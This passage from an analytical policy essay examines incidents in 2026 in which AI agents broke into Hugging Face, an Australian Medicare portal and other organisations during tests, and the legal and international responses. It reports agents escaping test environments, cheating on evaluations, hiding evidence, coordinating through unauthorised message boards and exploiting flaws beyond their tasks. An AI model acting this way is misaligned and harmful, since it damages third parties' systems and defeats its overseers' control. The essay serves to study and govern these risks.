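Agents also broke into real organisations other than Hugging Face during tests. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The evaluations were misconfigured, and one of the models, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Other test incidents have involved Meta and Google.

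Anthropic's incidents are harder to interpret because of the misconfiguration. An agent told to hack a simulated company, but mistakenly given access to a real one, may attack the real one while following its instructions as it understands them. The attack is unauthorised because the systems' owner never agreed to it, but the agent need not have a goal that conflicts with its developers' intentions. The Hugging Face agents, by contrast, wrote that they were exceeding their task.

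Incidents show that agents can take unsanctioned actions but not how often they do, because nobody knows how many uneventful runs there were for each incident. AISI has published figures that include uneventful runs. In cyber tests in July 2026, it counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8% of runs, with a 95% interval of about 4–14%. Counting runs is better than counting actions because an agent that has broken one rule may be more likely to break another. Wijk and colleagues cite AISI's report on the incident as a sign that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards.

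AISI also tested for unrequested attacks in a full simulation, with no real systems at risk. An early version of GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with something the target gets from a supplier, such as a software package. AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers for GPT-6 Astra.

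AISI counted completed attacks, and GPT-6 Astra is a much better hacker than the other model, so it would complete more of them even if both tried equally often. The difference between the two models therefore does not show that GPT-6 Astra is nearly five times as inclined to attack. A count of attempts would measure inclination better. The 29.2% is also not comparable with the 8% from July, because the 29.2% counts a particular kind of finished attack in a simulation, while the 8% counts any run with an unsanctioned action.

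None of these rates applies to ordinary use. The surveyors' invoice agent is not told to hack anything or given days to work on an impossible task. If it runs on a commercial product, it usually has safeguards that the test agents lacked. After the break-in, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by more than 99% when the model had the software and standing instructions of a commercial product.

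That reduction is large, but OpenAI measured it itself and only on one kind of test. Even if only one task in a million led to an unauthorised attack, ten million tasks a day would lead to ten attacks a day. Nobody has published a reliable rate for ordinary use, so the evidence supports only a modest version of the control premise, that agents sometimes attack without being told to, at least in cyber tests with reduced safeguards.

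### The UN panel's three conditions

In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Yoshua Bengio argues that all three of his conditions for loss of control (misalignment, capability and a permissive environment) "came together in a real system, not a laboratory". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published the piece with its brief on the incident, released on the same day as the leaders' Call.

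According to the brief, the agents' misaligned goal was to cheat on an evaluation and conceal the evidence. Common Dreams quotes the experts as calling it "a goal that developers had not assigned". The experts treat escaping the test environment and reaching the internet as intermediate goals toward that end. A random error would not explain why hundreds of agents kept pursuing the same goal for days.

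It is less clear how far this goal was from the one OpenAI had set. OpenAI wanted the agents to pass a test, and in a sense they were trying to. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Nothing in the findings suggests that the agents wanted to harm Hugging Face or to gain power for its own sake.

Reward hacking does not explain everything either. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help others cheat. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to do this unless it had already given up on passing. Many of the volunteers may have, since coordinators looked for agents with little budget left and reminded at least one that it had no score to lose. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together, and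 one of its researchers suggested that this might explain why agents took orders from one another. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate that possibility.

The evidence for capability is stronger. The agents found and exploited previously unknown flaws and moved through a company's live network. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached, even with much more time. Tests of single agents, such as AISI's cyber ranges, could therefore underestimate what many agents can do together.

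The environment gave the agents a shared service, exposed logins, long running times and little effective supervision. It also gave most of the agents on the board a task they could not complete. OpenAI found that agents could become more likely to join in as their tasks got harder and as they were allowed to reason more.

The panel defines loss of control as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop a system, so whether this incident qualifies depends on the word "reliably". OpenAI stopped its agents once it tried, within hours of the alert on 19 July. But it had failed to constrain them for weeks, and Hugging Face ended the attack on its own systems. It seems fair to call this a temporary and local loss of control, caused more by a failure to notice than by any ability of the agents to resist shutdown.

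The panel does not predict a severe loss of control or estimate its likelihood or timing, but it does not find this uncertainty reassuring. In its view, OpenAI's success in stopping these agents does not show that people will be able to stop more capable ones, which may be better at finding loopholes and hiding what they do.

### A security failure or goals learned in training

The panel's default interpretation is that the break-in was an ordinary security failure, except that the intruders were AI agents. OpenAI gave many tests the same login to a shared service, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also points to gaps in monitoring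 and governance. A human intruder could have used the same openings. On this view, the remedy is better isolation, fewer shared credentials and staff who stop a test when an alarm goes off.

The other reading, which the panel considers more serious, is that training taught the agents to pursue their own goals and knowingly break rules. OpenAI's report contains some evidence for this. OpenAI reviewed the training runs behind the main research model and found that cheating had become more common as training went on. In one of those runs, attempts to probe and exploit the surrounding systems had also become more common. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as frequent, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data they should not have shared, rose sharply.

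OpenAI also found cases where training had directly rewarded such behaviour. It asked one agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw in the setup, got hold of the original and handed in a copy. The automatic grading gave it a positive reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Another agent had to change the time on a social media post, but the page offered no way to do that. The agent discovered that its browser had far more privileges than it needed, used them to take control of the machine and change the time, and also received a reward.

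*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, identifies the incident as a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that worked in training but causes unintended behaviour elsewhere. That reading fits this evidence, and OpenAI now accepts much of it. According to the news site CyberScoop, the company concluded that the break-in was a failure of alignment as much as of security. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), from OpenAI, describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

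Both explanations can be true, because poor security explains why the agents were able to get out, and training may explain why they tried. The research model went through part of its training while the unauthorised message board and internet access were available, so poor security also gave it a chance to learn that such shortcuts exist. Better isolation in May might have prevented some of the behaviour in July as well as the damage.

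OpenAI describes the incident as a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. If that is right, removing the impossible tasks would do much to solve the problem. The panel is less reassured, because researchers have seen misaligned goals in other cases. AISI's results are also evidence that the incident was not a fluke, although they too come from cyber tests.

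### What would separate the two explanations

The most useful evidence would come from counting a model's attempts to break out, whether or not they succeed. Researchers could do this by putting the same model in a well-isolated copy of the test environment. If it kept trying even though every attempt failed, better security would have contained the problem without removing its cause. If it stopped after meeting a clear barrier, the original environment's weak security would seem to be the main reason it broke out.

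Researchers could also compare versions of the model saved at different points in training, on the same tasks in the same environment. A steady rise in attempts would suggest that training causes the behaviour. OpenAI's figures already suggest such a rise, but they describe behaviour during training, when the tasks and tools may have changed along with the model. A more capable model might also probe its surroundings more often just because it notices more openings. To address this, OpenAI could train two copies from the same starting point, give one no reward for cheating, and compare how they behave afterwards.

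Agents' behavior on impossible tasks needs to be compared with their behavior on tasks that have an honest but slow solution. If agents attacked only when they had no legitimate way to succeed, the cause would be narrower than a general readiness to break rules. Repairing the test would be much less likely to fix the problem if they also attacked when the slow solution was available.

The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of serious incidents to examine whether specific training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly and whether the developer's remedies would address its causes. METR also wants to know whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. A full investigation could take weeks or months. The investigation at OpenAI took six days, and its agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

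Wijk and colleagues also could not question or rerun the research model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and told them that its own researchers could not use it either. That is a sensible precaution with a model that has just broken into another company, but it means nobody can do the most direct experiments unless OpenAI restores the model.

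## Whether each government can manage the risks alone

The break-in at Hugging Face is a weak example of harm that crosses borders. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, so US authorities could have dealt with it under their own law. Another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website about three weeks earlier, and that case is a better test of whether such harm crosses borders.

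The premise combines four claims, some much better supported than others. One is that attacks cross borders, which was true long before AI agents existed. In October 2026 Australia's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, reported that hackers linked to China, Russia and North Korea had targeted Australia and its allies. It had issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, an 80% rise, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026). But a country can often keep out foreign attackers the same way it keeps out domestic ones. The Australian website was outdated, and after the break-in the responsible minister asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected platform, as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports. Australia could have moved the data earlier without help from other countries.

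Countries also run the same software. In October several Australian government websites went offline for urgent repairs after researchers used AI to find vulnerabilities in a popular programming language. Anyone else running the same code was also vulnerable. But one patch can protect every country, and it mostly requires cooperation among the people who find the flaw, maintain the code and use it. Governments matter more when one of them finds a flaw and keeps it secret for its own use. The WannaCry ransomware spread to some 150 countries in 2017 using an exploit that, according to Microsoft, came from the US National Security Agency.

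The claim that developers and victims fall under different laws is newer. If a foreign developer's agent breaks into the surveyors' file server during a test, the precautions for that test depend on another country's law. The remaining claim, that lax rules in one country expose people in others, follows partly from this. The Australian case does not support the stronger claim that companies will move to wherever the rules are loosest, since OpenAI was testing its models as an American company.

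### The Medicare break-in

Early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States), an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which cites documents the Australian government released on 23 November. The agent then turned to a portal where researchers look up aggregate statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

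The portal refused some of the agent's requests. The agent found that the server would carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page without an account or password. It read some of the portal's program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, rated the impact as low.

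Unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which had been told to hack something, this agent was given a research question. It lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so the case still provides little evidence about commercial products. But the case does extend the evidence for the control premise beyond cyber tests.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, during a review of past tests and training that followed the Hugging Face incident. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia at an address the public uses to report security flaws. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox. On 15 September they confirmed the flaw, informed the Australian Signals Directorate and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September.

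| Delay | Days | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's record of it (19 June to 12 August) | 54 | Better monitoring of the agent, or of the portal |
| From that record to the email (12 August to 10 September) | 29 | A legal duty to notify |
| From the email to the prime minister's office (10 to 19 September) | 9 | A known government contact for such incidents |

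A duty to notify within 72 hours of discovery would have brought the email forward by at least 26 days, but would not have shortened the nearly eight weeks in which neither OpenAI nor Australia had noticed the break-in. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Australia might never have discovered it without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. His admission supports the spillover premise better than the break-in itself, which did little damage.

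The email also shows a weakness in the usual way of reporting flaws, which suits someone who has found a flaw but not exploited it. OpenAI's agent had already exploited this one, but OpenAI described a "security vulnerability" and offered supporting evidence, much as an outside researcher would. Services Australia treated the message as that kind of report, checking the flaw and taking the portal offline within a week.

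### Whether OpenAI had to tell anyone

No law appears to have required OpenAI to tell Australia. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that notifying was at their own discretion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. A note prepared for the minister on 18 September also said that the incident had no regulatory implications.

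Australia's breach-reporting laws generally put the duty to report on the organisation that suffered the breach. The Privacy Act requires organisations to report a breach of personal information they hold if it is likely to cause serious harm. Operators of critical infrastructure must report serious incidents within 12 or 72 hours, depending on the impact. OpenAI neither operated the portal nor held its data. Legislators had little reason to make intruders report their own break-ins, because intruders normally want to hide them.

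It is less clear whether the break-in was a crime. Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence for a person to intentionally access restricted data knowing that the access is unauthorised. The agent is not a person, and OpenAI says the incident was unintentional. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also claims that the agent broke no current law, but the lack of an investigation doesn't prove that. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave no direct answer when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges for that reason.

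The parliamentary inquiry has mainly added to the record of what happened. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, one more than Albanese had named in September. It had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents. Kwon apologised for the late warning and promised that OpenAI would in future notify victims before it fully understood an incident. It had recently told New South Wales within 48 hours about another break-in, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The inquiry's final report was due on 30 November.

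A separate rapid review by government agencies produced 18 recommendations, which Albanese published on 10 November. The government has not released the review's findings, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. Outsiders therefore can't compare the recommendations with the findings.

### What national and regional rules can do

Australia has accepted all 18 recommendations, but one only tells the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that this creates no new duty. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that Albanese has gone further and promised mandatory reporting and a regulator that can impose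 penalties, in legislation planned for 2027.

The review also suggested a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. Prosecutors would have to show that the developer had not taken reasonable steps, which would avoid the difficulty of proving that somebody intended the break-in. The review also recommended protecting companies that promptly report incidents and near misses. Unless that protection is clear, the new offence could discourage companies from reporting because they fear prosecution.

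Australia can put pressure on OpenAI because the company wants to do business there. OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to be the main buyers of computing power at large planned data centres that still need government clearance. A country without such projects, or with a smaller market, would have less influence. Even Australia faces resistance from the US government, which has criticised Australia's other plans for technology companies as censorship, according to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026).

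The California law that governs OpenAI would probably not have helped. Since January 2026 it has required developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to a state emergency office within 15 days of discovery. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists these incidents, which include a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury and deception by a model that increases catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a California Assembly analysis. Nothing known about the Medicare break-in comes near these thresholds.

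California's law covers models that a company uses only internally. Under its text, as published by CounselStack, incident reports must state whether internal use was involved, and companies mustit confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from such use. So the state would have received a report about an unreleased model if the harm had been great enough. New York's similar law, which takes effect in January 2027, has a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. But under both laws companies report to state officials, who have no general duty to pass the reports to a victim abroad.

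The European Union has the strongest powers over the models themselves. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, protect the models and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under a voluntary code that OpenAI has signed, developers have five days to submit a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach.

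It is debatable whether these rules would cover a European version of the Medicare case. The act defines serious incidents by their consequences, such as deaths or major disruption of infrastructure, and it is less certain to cover an unreleased prototype than a released model. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) identify a broader gap in *When AI Agents Attack*, a paper for the research institute Carnegie Europe. EU law mainly checks products before they reach the market, but an agent's behaviour depends on the tools, data and permissions it receives later. The act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which may include some of the most powerful cyber agents.

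The US federal government relies on a voluntary White House accord. President Trump and six technology companies signed it on 29 September, and it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press reported. An auditor might have noticed that OpenAI's tests were poorly supervised. But neither the US government nor a foreign government can enforce the accord. A bill in Congress would require companies to report dangerous behaviour by their models, but there is no general federal duty to do so yet.

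| Rule | Who receives reports | Would it have covered the Medicare break-in? |
|---|---|---|
| Australian breach laws now in force | Australian authorities | No, because OpenAI neither ran the portal nor held its data |
| California's frontier AI law | A California state office | Probably not, because the harm was too small |
| EU AI Act and its code | The European Commission and national authorities | No, because the victim was outside the EU; a European case would be debatable |
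| White House accord | Nobody is legally entitled to one | No |
| Australia's planned law | The Australian government | Probably, depending on the final wording |

Governments could close some of the gaps in the table on their own. Australia could pass a law, and California could lower its thresholds. A treaty would be useful mainly for making reporting duties similar enough that developers don't face dozens of different deadlines, and for getting reports to victims in countries that have no such law.

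### Agreements that already cover cyberattacks

Governments could build on existing agreements. In 2015 a UN-appointed group of experts agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace, and the General Assembly called on all members to follow them. Under these norms, states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts involving computers, should respond to requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack, and should encourage people to report vulnerabilities responsibly. In 2025 UN members agreed to replace a series of temporary working groups with a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, to discuss these norms.

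The norms on helping victims and reporting vulnerabilities apply well enough to an attack that no person ordered, since they do not depend on anyone's motive. The norm about territory fits badly because it depends on a state knowing what is happening. Under guidance that UN experts agreed on in 2021, a state should take reasonable steps once it learns of harmful activity, but is not expected to monitor everything on its territory. Even OpenAI did not know in June that the Medicare break-in was happening, and found it only after it had ended.

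The permanent forum could discuss AI agents and write guidance on them. But it decides by consensus, so any state can block a decision, and it has no power to inspect a company or its models.

Cybercrime treaties mostly cover intentional acts. The Budapest Convention, which has about 80 parties including the United States and Australia, requires them to make unauthorised access a crime "when committed intentionally". A newer UN convention, which opened for signature in October 2025 and takes effect after 40 ratifications, uses the same condition. Both clearly cover a criminal who sends an agent to break into a bank, but they may not cover the researcher who gave an agent a question about medical spending.

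The rules on company liability do not close this gap. Under the Budapest Convention, a company can be liable if poor supervision made a crime possible, but only if a person under its authority committed the crime for its benefit. If no person committed a crime, the company is not liable under this rule. Countries may go further in their own law, as Australia's proposed offence of failing to prevent harm would. The treaties would be more useful for investigations, because they help police preserve and exchange electronic evidence before anyone knows whether a person was behind the attack.

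Incident-response teams, the specialists in governments and companies who contain intrusions and warn others, have the least difficulty with an agent that nobody ordered to attack. They need to know how an intruder got in and how to remove it, and much less often whether anyone intended the attack. Many teams belong to FIRST, a worldwide association founded in 1990, and EU members have a network of their own. The UN also keeps a directory of government contacts for serious cyber incidents.

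These networks can act only on incidents that someone reports to them. OpenAI wrote to one agency's public inbox, and five days later that agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, which has close ties to its foreign counterparts. Csernatoni and Pawlak call for shared channels for reporting anomalous agent behaviour and common standards for classifying failures, because isolated malfunctions may otherwise be hard to distinguish from the start of a wider campaign. Existing response teams could run such channels, but would still depend on developers to report what their agents had done.

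### When a state is responsible

International law generally does not hold a state responsible for what private companies do on its territory. Under the rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs and of people acting on its instructions or under its direction or control. There is no sign that the US government directed OpenAI's agent towards Medicare, so on the known facts the break-in was not an act of the United States.

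The answer would be different if a government's own cyber unit had launched the agent. Under the same rules, a state is responsible even when its officials exceed their authority or disobey instructions, and it would be odd if it could escape responsibility because its software did so. Csernatoni and Pawlak agree that states remain responsible for the cyber operations they deploy, but expect that responsibility to become harder to prove. Investigators would have to establish who launched the agent, and perhaps which of its steps anyone had planned.

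A state can also be at fault for failing to prevent harm by others, under a principle called due diligence. The principle goes back partly to the Corfu Channel case of 1949, in which mines in Albanian waters had damaged British warships. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known of the mines and had not warned the ships. The court said every state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. Governments disagree on whether due diligence is a binding rule in cyberspace or only a voluntary norm.

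Even if the rule were binding, it would probably not have applied to the Medicare break-in. The US government would have had to know of the break-in, or at least have had good reason to know, and many lawyers would also require more serious harm. Washington could find a future case harder to dismiss, because after more than 100 notifications it can hardly claim to be unaware that agents in American tests sometimes break into other people's systems. But general knowledge of a danger differs from knowledge of a particular attack, and no international court has decided how much general knowledge would be enough.

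A victim may also blame the wrong party. Suppose an agent escapes from an American test and breaks into a hospital in a country that already suspects the United States of spying on it. The hospital's government might see that a capable intruder used unknown flaws from an American address and conclude that an intelligence service was responsible. When Hugging Face was attacked, it could not tell at first who had done it. A national reporting law could prevent this mistake only if the warning reached the other government in time and that government believed it.

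### Whether two governments would be enough

A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that the world needs much more than national rules in the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based. If American law had required OpenAI to isolate its agents, monitor them and warn foreign victims within three days, Australia would have been much safer without passing a law or joining a new body. Two governments can usually agree more quickly than 193, and these two already have a channel for AI incidents. Each also has police, courts and technical agencies that can make companies comply.

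For accidents in frontier testing, this objection is largely right. The best place to prevent a test from attacking outsiders is where the test runs, and only the host country has full legal power there. But the host may not use this power to protect foreigners. Strict isolation slows American companies down and costs them money, while some of the benefit goes to people who cannot vote in American elections. Under California's reporting thresholds, for example, an agent could break into many foreign websites without doing enough damage to trigger a report.

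An agreement between Washington and Beijing could in principle restrict future releases of open-weight models, since several of the leading ones come from China, but it could not recall copies that people have already downloaded. Open models are only months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, so the two governments would have to reach a deal soon to keep abilities like those of GPT-6 Astra from spreading through open releases. Once such abilities spread, every country would need its own defences against people who run the models privately.

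An agreement between the two could also leave other countries more dependent on them. In early July 2026 Csernatoni and Pawlak described a US export-control order that required Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which in effect disabled them for every customer. The order may have had a sound security purpose, but it showed that foreign defenders could lose a tool through a decision their governments had no part in.

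Access was unequal even without such orders. After Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing in June, a hospital in a country outside the programme could install the resulting patches but not use Mythos to search its own systems. Csernatoni and Pawlak expect hospitals, utilities and small towns to be among the most vulnerable because they have fewer technical staff and less spare equipment.

Few governments could check for themselves whether the United States and China were keeping an agreement on model safety. Britain can rely on AISI, which companies give early access to their models. Australia opened an AI Safety Institute only in early 2026. After the Medicare break-in, Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, said the country had "no federal oversight of AI models", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards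 push* (2026). The Australian Computer Society has since asked where the government will find qualified people to test models and investigate incidents. Poorer countries would find it even harder to hire such people. Sharing test results or testing staff would cost these countries far less than each building an institute.

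## Which risks are cited in calls for international institutions

Nearly all the international appeals about AI in 2026 are for shared testing or incident reports, but the reasons for them changed during the year. When the UN Security Council debated AI in September 2025, speakers worried mainly about military use and misinformation, according to WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword*. David Lammy, speaking for Britain, warned of miscalculation and unintended escalation in armed conflicts. A year later, several leaders began by citing AI systems that had broken into other people's computers.

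### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva. The attack on Hugging Face had not happened yet, and neither OpenAI nor Australia had noticed the break-in at the Medicare portal. The panel therefore based its warnings on more general evidence.

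According to UN News' *‘The science is here’*, the panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that some have not. It also warned that criminals had used AI in cyberattacks and that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users".

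The report also covered jobs, human rights, child safety and the gap between rich and poor countries. It cited estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers, and China 15%. The panel's proposed next steps all depend on sustained investment in states' own ability to shape, evaluate and deploy AI. The argument for shared rules came from Secretary-General António Guterres, who told governments not to wait because the further AI advances without such rules, the less say governments will have in the outcome.

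The panel's 21 September brief covers the Hugging Face break-in. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) reports that the panel reviewed practices from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, including incident reports, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards. Qinghua Lu, a panel member, warned that these practices may not be enough as agents become more capable and harder to monitor. The panel's work will inform the next Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

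In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI developers called for international action for a different reason. They feared that AI would soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", urged the US government to back an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of development.

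In this argument, break-ins are mainly an early warning. Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor and Meta executive who signed, cited ExploitGym, the test the Hugging Face agents were taking, as evidence that agents can exploit real flaws. Other signatories had doubts about the remedy. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

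### From break-ins to three requests

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September. The full text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is under 300 words long and describes the incidents in one sentence, about AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". The leaders add that scientists and executives are warning that development could outpace the ability to manage new risks. This evidence supports some of their three requests more strongly than others.

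The leaders ask companies for transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. This only partly addresses the point about testing safeguards. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face used a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a duty to test models before release would not have covered it. Independent evaluators might have helped more if they had been able to examine how OpenAI isolated and monitored its tests. It is also unclear who would make the testing mandatory, because the leaders are asking companies, which can bind only themselves.

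The leaders ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and give every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation. Of these requests, the break-ins best support shared reporting, because a victim can't always discover an intrusion alone. Australia, for example, did not discover the break-in at its Medicare portal. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, one of the Call's initial signatories, made that break-in public two days after the Call appeared. His office had learned of it four days earlier.

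The leaders also ask UN members to build on existing mechanisms and explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. This request has the weakest connection to the break-ins, because they showed how agents behaved under poor supervision by their developers rather than what a model is capable of. States might have met when OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical on 1 September. The Medicare case would probably not have triggered a meeting, because the portal accepted instructions without a password and breaking in does not seem to have required exceptional ability. The argument for the institution therefore depends mostly on the warning about pace, for which the leaders give no example.

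The leaders mention AI systems "exploiting vulnerabilities" but make no request about the software flaws themselves, such as faster repairs or funding for the maintainers who make them.

### Twenty countries and the European Commission

The Call had 22 initial signatories, who were leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, attributes it to 22 countries, a common mistake. Finland has two signatories, Stubb and Prime Minister Petteri Orpo. Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the Commission. Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed through their foreign ministers.

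Von der Leyen's signature does not commit the EU's 27 member states, and only eight of their leaders signed. But the Commission can enforce the EU's AI Act against frontier developers, so it has more power over them than most of the 20 countries do.

The United States, China, Britain and France are missing from the initial list (Hindustan Times, 2026). Other leaders can still endorse the Call. It is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds, so governments would have to negotiate all the details of an institution.

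Guterres welcomed the Call and repeated its request for an institution almost word for word. In his farewell address to world leaders on 22 September, he also asked for the "responsible pacing" of AI and warned against killer robots. The Call's signatories had not asked for slower development or rules on weapons.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, welcomed the week's appeals but wanted enforceable measures. He asked every country to license AI companies, make them liable for harm and bar those that fail basic safety requirements from its market. He also wanted criminal liability for executives and a halt to the most dangerous work, especially on AI systems that improve themselves. Aguirre expresses much more alarm than the leaders do, but he wants individual countries to enforce all of these measures.

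### The Security Council briefings

*UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, which held the Council's presidency that month, convened the meeting. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents were also involved in a May incident at RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and Anthropic had reported a fourth case of its models reaching outside systems during tests.

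In The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*, a European diplomat said the central issue was whether algorithms interacting with each other could one day trigger a war. None of the break-ins came close to triggering one.

*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* began with agents that had acted against instructions, escaped containment and launched coordinated cyberattacks. Bengio then named three global threats: catastrophic misuse (for example, by terrorists), concentration of power and loss of control. The attacks he described are evidence for loss of control, but not much evidence about terrorists or who will hold power.

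Bengio's requests fit the summer's incidents more closely than the Call's do. He wants developers to show independent experts that a system is safe to train as well as to deploy, a requirement that would have covered OpenAI's research model. He also wants a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, compulsory liability insurance, and licences for frontier AI like those for medicines, aircraft and nuclear energy. He spoke of international agreements but did not ask for a new institution. However, he argued that no Council member could contain the threat alone, which the Call does not claim.

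Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, distinguished misuse of AI from loss of control over it and considered both serious enough for the Security Council. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reports that he suggested "narrow" agreements that every member state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also wanted evaluations to keep pace with development. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* quotes him calling for "common global standards" for testing models for both kinds of risk. According to the Hürriyet Daily News, he also asked for verification and international reporting of serious safety incidents.

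Amodei's main example of misuse was bioterrorism, although Anthropic had documented a large cyberattack carried out with its own model. A narrow agreement on biological weapons may be easier to reach, since a treaty already bans them while many states run their own cyber operations, but it would not address cyberattacks.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, named two ways AI could go wrong. One was that "we could lose control of the future to AI", as Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) quotes him. The other was that a person, company or country could use the most powerful models to impose its views on everyone else. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*, he asked for standards on capabilities, risk assessment, safeguards and incident reporting, and wanted accountable governments to shape them through democratic processes. Standards on capabilities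 and safeguards would also bear on attacks by criminals, which he did not name as one of the two dangers.

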